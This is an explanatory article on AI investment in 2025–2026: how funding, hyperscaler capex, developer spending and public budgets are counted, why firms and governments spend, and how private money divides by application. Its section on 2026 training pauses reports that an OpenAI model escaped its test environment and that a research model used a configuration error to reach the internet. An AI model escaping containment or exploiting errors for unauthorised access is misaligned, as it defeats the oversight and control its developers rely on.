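# Investment in AI: why it is made, where it goes and what it implies for the pace of progress

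## What counts as AI investment

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that companies, financiers and governments put into developing AI systems and into the chips, buildings and power supplies they run on. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet together spent about half a trillion dollars on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, much of it for AI. Many forecasts of AI progress start from such figures, because more capable systems have generally taken more computing power to build. But published totals for "AI investment" in the same year can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they include different things.

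AI investment is worth tracking because it pays for the staff and computing power needed to build better systems. Those systems bring in revenue from customers or attract more investment, which funds further development. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are central to this cycle. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

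Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Its figures show the full cycle from spending to revenue to new investment. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In November the share sale and the private placements alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investment can also rest on expected revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, which means revenue covered well under half of its costs. The commentary relies on press reports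 of the accounts because OpenAI has not filed them publicly.

### Compute, capex and run rate

Compute means computing work, or the capacity to do it. Spending on compute covers specialised chips, data centres and electricity. Work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip that performs 10^15 of these every second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Analysts often state capacity as a number of standard chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at roughly 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip.

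Training builds a model by using chips to process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model each time someone gives it a question or task. The user may be a paying customer or one of the developer's own researchers.

Accountants divide the spending into capital expenditure and operating spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, buys things that last for years, here mainly chips, servers and data centres. Operating spending covers running costs such as salaries, electricity and chip rental. The same chip can therefore be capex for the company that owns it and an operating cost for the developer that rents it, so adding the two companies' spending can count the chip twice.

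Revenue figures can also mislead, because some are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to the end of September 2026 at about $35 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which summarises the amended prospectus, gives $16.96 billion for the last three months of that period. Multiplying that quarter by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion, nearly double the twelve-month figure. US accounting rules do not define the term "run rate", and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that some companies scale up recent bookings instead of revenue. The $105 billion that Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) gives for OpenAI and Anthropic combined in August 2026 is also annualised, and neither company had yet sustained sales at that rate for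 a year.

### The four ledgers

Money for AI is recorded in four separate places: funding of AI companies, capital expenditure by large cloud companies, operating spending by AI developers, and public budgets.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is the usual reference for the funding of AI companies. It draws on a commercial database of deals and puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% in a year and about forty times the $14.6 billion of 2013. The total reached $361 billion in 2021, fell to $201 billion by 2023 and then nearly tripled in two years.

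Corporate investment in this sense is the sum of four kinds of deal: private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Private investment means venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It came to $344.7 billion in 2025, up from about $151 billion the year before. Mergers and acquisitions came to about $214 billion. The money in an acquisition goes to the previous shareholders and doesn't by itself add chips or engineers, so the private investment figure is a better measure of new money for development.

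The "corporate investment" series leaves out more than its name suggests. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series adjusted for inflation, lists four exclusions: publicly traded companies, companies' internal research budgets, capital expenditure and public funding. For example, if Google spends billions of dollars of its own profits on AI research, the series does not include that spending.

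Part of that spending shows up in the second ledger, the capex of the hyperscalers, which are the companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) describes single sites that draw from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) uses company accounts to put the combined capex of the four largest at $496.7 billion for January to September 2026, including $175.7 billion by Amazon, up from a combined $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

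Capex of this kind is an imperfect measure of AI investment because it includes other spending and omits some spending on AI. It covers everything long-lived that the four companies buy, including Amazon's warehouses, although most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Some of the money buys no computing power yet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points to data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, and to the upkeep of existing systems. The four-company total also leaves out salaries and other builders such as Oracle and SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably not used at the frontier.

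The developers' own operating spending is much smaller. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Together with OpenAI's $34 billion, that makes about $47 billion, which covers rented compute, staff, marketing and other running costs. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides such costs into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but Epoch could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

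Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are missing from that $47 billion because their parent companies do not publish separate accounts for them. The missing figures are hard to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

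Public budgets are the hardest to total because the money is spread over many departments and goes to research grants, publicly owned supercomputers, purchases by ministries and armed forces, and sometimes shares in companies. Budgets also omit support that involves no payment, such as tax breaks. In China, state-initiated "guidance funds" invest both for profit and for government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year through one instrument in one country. That is large compared with the $12.4 billion of private AI investment recorded for China in 2025, which comes from a database that does not cover the guidance funds.

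### Promises and cash in the bank

Many of the biggest figures in the news are for money that nobody has spent yet, so they belong in none of the four ledgers. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres in the United States. The plan was to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, but Stanford HAI's timeline of the year lists it under "$500B".

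Signed contracts are firmer than announcements, but they are not spending either. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. The commitments run to 2045, and the company's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would take about 22 years to spend the full amount.

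The contracts vary a lot in how binding they are, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) shows. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Other payments depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers, so The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cautions that the eventual spending could be lower. A binding minimum is close to a debt, which makes it much stronger evidence of a company's plans than a maximum that can be cancelled.

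Even after a company receives investment, it may not spend the money for a while. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which thezvi counts among the main surprises of the prospectus. Revenue from customers had paid many of its bills. Some of what the press calls money raised never reaches the company. Anthropic's founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares in the November offering at $83 each and kept the proceeds of almost $2 billion.

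### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose an investor gives a developer $10 billion. The developer pays a cloud company $8 billion for computing capacity, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on chips. Adding the $10 billion of funding, the developer's $8 billion of operating spending and the cloud company's $6 billion of capital spending gives $24 billion of AI investment, though only $10 billion of new money entered. Of that $10 billion, the developer has $2 billion for salaries or savings, the cloud company has $2 billion for electricity, buildings and profit, and the chipmaker has $6 billion.

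All three entries are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The $10 billion figure is the right one for judging how much investors are willing to risk, but only the $6 billion figure is useful for estimating how much new hardware exists.

No fixed ratio can correct a total, because the overcount depends on timing. Cloud companies usually buy chips before the rent comes in. Suppose the cloud company borrows the $6 billion at the start, and the developer pays its $8 billion over four years. In the first year, the ledgers show $10 billion of funding, $6 billion of capex and $2 billion of operating spending, or $18 billion in all. New money is now $16 billion, because the lender's $6 billion adds to the investor's $10 billion. The overcount shrinks to $2 billion, then grows in later years as the rent arrives and pays off the loan.

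When the investor and the cloud company are the same firm, the ledgers again add up to $24 billion, but the firm is only $8 billion down overall. It invests $10 billion, gets $8 billion of that back as rent, and spends $6 billion on chips.

This last case resembles actual deals. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, Hindustan Times reports, and both rent computing power to it. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, was to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November placement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Critics call these circular deals. The chips are real, but a cloud company's sales to a developer it funds are weaker evidence of outside demand than sales to a customer it doesn't fund. However, Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google a total of at least $224.5 billion,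 more than five times what they have invested so far, so most of that money must come from elsewhere.

### Research and serving customers

The pace of progress also depends on what developers use their compute for. Research compute is used to run experiments, generate training data and train new models, all meant to produce better systems later, while serving compute is used to run existing models for customers and brings in revenue now. If a developer doubles its spending and all of the increase goes to serving, it has no more compute than before for building the next model.

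According to Anthropic's accounts, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude cost up to $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, compared with at most 44% a year earlier.

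The line between research and serving is blurred. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also had less capacity than its customers wanted, so the low share for serving partly reflects a shortage of chips. The distinction between research and serving also differs from that between training and inference. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code for the next model, that is inference, but it counts as research.

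## Why companies and governments spend so much on AI

Anthropic put two thirds of its compute into research in the first half of 2026. A company that does this spends money now for income that may arrive years later or not at all. Whether the spending makes sense depends on how large that income could be, how likely it is, and what the company would lose if it held back and a rival did not.

### The size of the prize

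Many estimates of what AI could earn start from wages. If a system does work that an employer now pays people to do, the employer saves the wages, and the seller of the system can charge for part of the saving. The expected yearly income of all sellers together is then

W × t × k × p

where W is the yearly wage bill, t is the share of paid work that AI could take over, k is the share of the saving that sellers keep after the cost of running the systems, and p is the chance that the technology gets that far. Because the income would last for years, it can justify spending more than one year's worth. Investors count later years for less, since money in hand could earn a return elsewhere. If they discount by 10% a year, ten years of income are worth 6.1 times a single year's.

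Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and half of that goes on wages, so W is $50 trillion. Suppose too that AI could take over a tenth of the work, that sellers would keep 20% of the saving, and that the chance of success is 50%. The expected income is $0.5 trillion a year, which would justify spending about $3.1 trillion today. According to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026), the bank UBS forecasts AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, or $3.9 trillion in all. If that total is reasonable, at least one of the assumptions above is too low.

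Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table keeps the sellers' share at 20% and varies the rest.

| Assumed effect of AI | Gain per year | Chance | Spending it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity rises by 0.66% | $0.66 trillion | 100% | $0.8 trillion |
| AI takes over a tenth of paid work | $5 trillion | 50% | $3.1 trillion |
| World output rises by 7% | $7 trillion | 50% | $4.3 trillion |
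| AI takes over half of paid work | $25 trillion | 50% | $15.4 trillion |
| AI takes over half of paid work, as a long shot | $25 trillion | 10% | $3.1 trillion |

The 0.66% in the top row comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than that over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%, the gain would be 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and he kept the figure when the paper was published in a journal in 2025. His estimate is for the United States, but the table applies it to the whole world for comparison.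 Even then, it justifies less spending than UBS expects for 2026 alone.

The larger estimates assume that AI reaches much more of the economy. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, compares Acemoglu's figure with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in world output over ten years, worth $7 trillion, and McKinsey's forecast of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. The top of McKinsey's range is about what AI would save by taking over half of all paid work.

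Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. A critical essay, *contra acemoglu on ai*, points out that Acemoglu's framework has four channels through which AI could raise productivity. His 0.66% figure includes only two of them, automating tasks that people do now and helping people with the tasks they keep. The figure also relies on existing estimates of which tasks AI can do, whereas companies are spending to increase the number of tasks AI can do. GATE, a model of optimal AI investment, instead allows automation to spread through the economy.

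An investor can agree with Acemoglu about the most likely outcome and still favour heavy spending. Someone who gives his estimate a 90% chance and the automation of half of all paid work a 10% chance gets an expected value of about $3.8 trillion, close to UBS's three-year total. About $3.1 trillion of that comes from the automation case. This makes the spending hard to argue against on present evidence, because a few years of modest productivity data would barely change the odds of an outcome already considered unlikely.

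The 20% share is a guess, but Anthropic's accounts show roughly what it would take. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partner fees. At the 66-cent margin, Anthropic would keep about $20 if a customer saved $100 and paid it $30. Outsiders don't know how much customers actually save.

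Cloud companies can estimate their returns more simply, because they rent out much of what they buy. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says servers earn back their cost in just under three years and last at least five or six, according to Globes' *ביל אקמן במכתב אופטימי לעתיד ה־AI* (2026), which reports on a letter from the investment firm Pershing Square. Servers that return a third of their cost every year for five years yield about 20% a year. Amazon buys them only months before use, so it can match orders to demand. Buildings are a longer commitment, because Amazon pays for them about two years before they open, though they can last 30 years or more. These figures are Jassy's own, and they hold only if customers keep renting at today's prices.

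### Rivalry

The calculation so far has treated all the sellers as one. Each company also has to consider whether a competitor will succeed first, and that can push total spending above what success is worth to society.

Suppose a breakthrough is worth $100 billion to the first company to make it and nothing to the others, and any company can buy a 50% chance of making it for $20 billion. With four companies in the race, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.75%, so each can expect about $23.4 billion, more than it spends. A fifth company would bring that down to $19.4 billion, so it stays out. The four spend $80 billion between them. But the third company raises the overall chance of a breakthrough only from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth $12.5 billion, and the fourth adds only $6.25 billion. Most of what these two can expect to win comes from reducing their rivals' chances of winning.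 If the breakthrough is also worth $100 billion to society, the best number of companies is two.

Economists including Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz worked on models of such races around 1980. In the version by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm spends a sum x at the start, which buys it a chance h(x) of success in each period. If the prize is worth P, the rivals' combined chance per period is H and the discount rate is r, the firm's expected profit is

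P × h(x) / (H + h(x) + r) − x

The fraction is the chance of winning, discounted for the wait. With free entry, too many firms join, as in the example. But a firm doesn't necessarily spend more when it faces stronger competition, because a larger H makes it more likely that its money is wasted. Among evenly matched firms, each spends less as more rivals join, even though the breakthrough comes sooner.

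Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying once somebody wins. Leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, expected profit becomes

(P × h(x) − x) / (H + h(x) + r)

A faster rival now also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay, so each firm's best response to more effort from its rival is to spend more.

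AI developers spend in both ways. Salaries and short rentals stop when a project stops, as in Lee and Wilde's model. Data centres are closer to Loury's model, as are contracts like Anthropic's with Google, which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. So the common claim that every AI company must match its rivals dollar for dollar is only partly right, and it gets weaker as long commitments make up more of the spending. Competition can also ease when one company is far ahead, but that was hardly the case in autumn 2026, when Meta claimed to have drawn level with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed that Google was "leading at the frontier" again, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

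Pichai also made the best-known statement of the rivalry motive. In July 2024 he said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting (Heffernan, 2026, *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*). Heffernan, who writes for investors, agrees for two reasons. A company with spare chips can move them between research, cloud customers and its own products, while a company short of chips has to wait, because today's capacity depends on decisions made about two years ago.

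The standard formula for this decision is the one shopkeepers use to decide how much to stock. If each missing unit costs u in lost profit and each idle unit costs o, the best capacity has a u / (u + o) chance of meeting all demand. If a missing chip costs three times as much as an idle one, a company should build until it has a 75% chance of having enough, which will usually leave it with some spare. Pichai's claim therefore implies that a sensible company should expect to overbuild somewhat. How much depends on the ratio of u to o. No company publishes that ratio, and executives who have to defend large budgets have a reason to describe it as high.

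Meta's case shows how little a company may know when it commits money to AI. On a podcast in October 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled agreeing at the end of the previous year to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on models his team had not yet seen (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that his finance chief had warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive, and that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said it was "not clear at all" that the plan would succeed. Zuckerberg and Wang were both recalling a bet they believed had just succeeded, and executives whose bets had failed would probably be less willing to discuss them.

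Zuckerberg has another reason to spend on AI because Meta's apps reach people largely through phones, where Apple and Google set the rules. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, describes Meta's AI programme as an attempt to own the whole product this time. A company with that aim may build its own model even when renting one would be cheaper.

Other executives talked more about customers than about rivals in autumn 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Jassy indicated that Amazon would spend considerably more in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026, according to Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026). A company with more customers than it can serve would expand even without a race. It is hard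 to tell from outside whether demand or rivalry is driving the spending, not least because the customers waiting at one cloud company include AI developers that are themselves racing.

The value of defending an existing business is easier to estimate. Google's search business took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $250 billion a year. Suppose that staying out of AI carried a one-in-five chance of losing half of it. The expected loss would be $25 billion a year, worth about $150 billion over ten years at a 10% discount rate. That is less than Alphabet's capital budget for 2026 alone, even though it treats all the lost revenue as lost profit. Unless the threat is much more likely than that, defending search can't justify the spending, and the case for it has to rest mostly on new income from cloud customers and AI products.

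AI can also damage the business it is meant to protect. According to Portfolio, Google's commercial chief, Philipp Schindler, admitted that searches in its AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones, and growth in search revenue fell from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. A company with no competitors might hold back such a product, but once a rival offers something similar, the old revenue is at risk either way, so the company may as well lose it to its own product.

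### What the seller keeps

Judging by past innovations, 20% is probably a generous guess for the share of the gain that sellers keep. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The rest went to everyone else, mostly through lower prices and better products.

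The 2.2% starts from an initial share of 7%, which shrinks as competitors catch up. If the benefit to society lasts for ever but the innovator's share of it decays at a rate d, the innovator's part of the total value is

7% × r / (r + d)

At a discount rate of 10%, a share that starts at 7% and falls by 20% a year is worth as much as a permanent share of 2.3%, close to Nordhaus's figure. If sellers keep this declining share instead of 20% for ten years, the spending justified by a 50% chance of automating half of all paid work falls from $15.4 trillion to about $2.9 trillion.

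After the internet boom, Nordhaus used the numbers to examine whether share prices in the late 1990s had made sense. He found that they could have, if the new technology companies had kept 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth. That would have added $6 trillion to their value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept 7%, the increase would have been less than $0.5 trillion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators get only a tiny fraction of the social return.

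The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of American business, so AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share. Some innovators keep far more, and few industries have needed this much capital to enter. But several causes of the low average are also present in AI. Engineers change jobs and take methods with them. Competitors can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and get some of its ability for much less than it cost to develop. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with suitable chips can run them without paying the developer. This limits what others can charge for similar work.

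A shorter lead is worth less. If being ahead earns $10 billion a year, a ten-year lead is worth $61 billion today at a 10% discount rate, and a one-year lead is worth $9 billion. An AI company can also lose its customers while it still owes money to its suppliers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes billions for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time.

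Customers already seem to be getting a good part of the gains. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and greater efficiency, though it says its margins held up. Zuckerberg wants Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to stay free for most people, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Meta hopes to earn money from transaction fees, subscriptions and business tools instead.

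Chips and data centres are much harder to copy than a training method, so more of the profit may go to whoever owns or makes them. The Pershing Square letter reports that the big cloud companies' shares had risen by an average of 8% in 2026, compared with 44% for an index of American chipmakers. Investors seemed more confident in the companies selling the equipment than in those buying it. Easy copying may even give developers a reason to keep spending, because a developer whose lead lasts only a year needs new advances every year to stay ahead.

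Copying can also turn a race with too many companies into one with too few. In the earlier example, the breakthrough was worth $100 billion both to the winner and to society, and four companies were too many. If it is worth $1 trillion to society and the winner keeps a tenth, the fourth company adds $62.5 billion of expected benefit for its $20 billion. A fifth would add $31 billion but stays out because its own expected income is $19.4 billion, less than the $20 billion it would have to spend. Whether AI companies together spend too much or too little therefore depends on whether racing or copying has the larger effect, and Nordhaus's 2.2% suggests they spend too little. Neither version of the example includes accidents or misuse, which would partly harm people outside the industry and which a hurried race could make more likely.

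### Governments

A government can count benefits that a company can't sell. If a research project costs $10 billion and produces $100 billion of benefits, but the innovator keeps only 2.2% of them ($2.2 billion), no company will pay for it. The project is still worthwhile for a government if more than a tenth of the benefits reach its own citizens. This is the classic argument for public research funding. It is strongest for things that are easy to copy, such as basic methods and open data, and much weaker for a data centre, whose owner can charge rent.

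Industrial policy has the narrower aim of keeping companies, factories and skilled jobs at home. Heffernan applies Pichai's argument to whole countries and warns that those which hold back will buy the same capability later, at a higher price, from whoever built it. Buying later may still be the better deal for a small country, since waiting costs little if AI services get cheaper every year and several suppliers compete. Building early makes more sense for a government that expects few suppliers or unreliable access to foreign ones.

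Security spending works more like insurance. If a hostile state's lead in military or cyber uses of AI could cause $2 trillion of damage, reducing the chance of it by one percentage point is worth $20 billion. Nobody can measure either number well, so governments can use such arguments to justify almost any budget. The arguments also lead states to race each other. If two states each spend $20 billion to get ahead of the other and end up level, both are poorer and no safer, unless the work has other uses. Yet either state would have been worse off if it had spent nothing while the other went ahead.

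Prestige is another motive for spending on AI, and it is even harder to quantify. Governments have long funded space programmes and national airlines partly for the standing they bring, and a national language model or supercomputer can have the same appeal. The motive is clearest when a government pays for a domestic system that is less capable than a foreign one at the same price, though officials can usually cite security as well.

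### The pauses of 2026

Rivalry does not rule out every slowdown, since some AI developers paused training in 2026. OpenAI did so twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and ended on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

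Spending, however, kept rising. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and that a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion. After the pauses, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than an earlier figure, and another $40 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds that it also expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. These figures come from unnamed people, and they don't show whether the $856 billion plan still stands.

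OpenAI was seeking $20 billion from investors, down from $30 billion, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). But it had more than $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September, and nothing in the report connects the smaller funding round with the pauses.

The published totals for Anthropic's commitments don't establish that it expanded its plans after its pause, though they give no sign of a cut either. The totals are $518 billion in Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, $807 billion a month later, and $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against comparing the first two. The $518 billion comes from an earlier confidential filing and covers a decade, while the $807 billion is a newspaper's estimate that includes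 spending Anthropic may never have to make.

The cloud companies' plans are easier to compare, because they update the same forecast every quarter. In July Alphabet raised its 2026 budget for the third time that year, to as much as $205 billion, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative*. In October it kept that budget unchanged and promised a significant increase for 2027. Amazon kept its forecast at $220 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion from $130 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, when analysts had expected about $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering capacity late.

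The pauses were too short and too cheap to test the race account properly. A developer with a compute bill of $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic's level in the third quarter of 2026, would waste about $1.2 billion if all its chips sat idle for eleven days. The actual cost is lower because the developer can use many of the chips to serve customers. Stopping doesn't save much money either. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion, or would owe it whether or not it used the capacity. A developer with such contracts can stop training for a while without changing its spending.

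Still, the pauses show that some developers can stop briefly, contrary to the strongest form of the argument. A short delay may serve a company's own interests even in a race, because a model that breaks out of its test environment can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Only a pause of many months, by one company while its rivals carried on, would show whether safety concerns can outweigh competitive pressure.

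UBS published its higher forecasts after the pauses. It said it would reconsider them if AI developers' revenue growth slowed markedly, if cloud companies had trouble filling their capacity, if more efficient methods sharply cut the need for compute, or if larger investments stopped producing better systems. The warning signs reported from its note did not include a halt in training for safety reasons.

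## How private investment is divided among applications

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025. About 42% went to a single category, which Stanford HAI calls AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Data management came next with 9%. Robots, self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) each received just over 2%.

| Focus area | Private investment in 2025 | Share of total |
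|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9.2% |
| Internet of Things (connected devices) | $14.6 billion | 4.2% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3.4% |
| Pharmaceuticals | $10.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | $8.4 billion | 2.4% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2.3% |
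| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2.3% |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Defence | $5.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Education | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Fourteen other areas | $58.3 billion | 16.9% |
| In no listed area | $35.7 billion | 10.3% |

### Problems with the categories

The largest category, at $143.2 billion, can include companies as different as a developer training a general model and a business renting out chips. CB Insights' *State of AI 2025* (2026), which draws on another database, reports that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raised $93.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for $86.3 billion of that. If Stanford HAI's largest category includes all of this money, language model developers make up about two thirds of that category. This share is only a rough guide, because the two databases don't cover the same deals.

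The 25 areas add up to about $309 billion, which leaves nearly $36 billion outside all of them. A company selling AI for farms, for example, has no obvious place in the list. Our World in Data notes that the database behind the figures identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags, so it may misclassify some.

How deals are sorted also matters for estimates of investment in generative AI, which means systems that produce text, images or code. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture capital for generative AI at $35.3 billion in 2025, while Stanford HAI's figure for private investment is $170.9 billion. The OECD's figure is smaller than the $40 billion that OpenAI alone raised that year, so it must leave out at least part of that round. The OECD explains in its data notes, *Preqin data*, that a deal can fall into several of its categories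 or none.

The figures also leave out what listed companies spend internally, such as Alphabet's funding of its self-driving company, Waymo, or Amazon's spending on warehouse robots. The table therefore understates spending most in fields where large established companies do much of the work.

The division has also changed a lot over time. According to the OECD, companies working on transport and self-driving vehicles attracted the most venture capital of any AI industry between 2012 and 2022, at $147.4 billion. IT infrastructure and hosting, where the OECD places Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, then took the lead, with $47.4 billion in 2024 and $109.3 billion in 2025. Investment in health and biotechnology rose during the pandemic, from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021, then fell to $12 billion in 2023 and returned to $20 billion in 2025. So the boom in general models has reduced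 health's share of the total but has not stopped investment in it.

### A few large deals in one country

Stanford HAI counts 5,505 funding rounds in 2025. Only 28 were above $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and 4,464 were below $50 million. The average round was $66.5 million. In the OECD's data, the median round was $5 million, and rounds above $1 billion accounted for almost half of the money invested.

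OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was the largest private round in history at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026). It exceeded the year's combined investment in medical AI, pharmaceuticals, self-driving cars and robotics, which was $38.1 billion.

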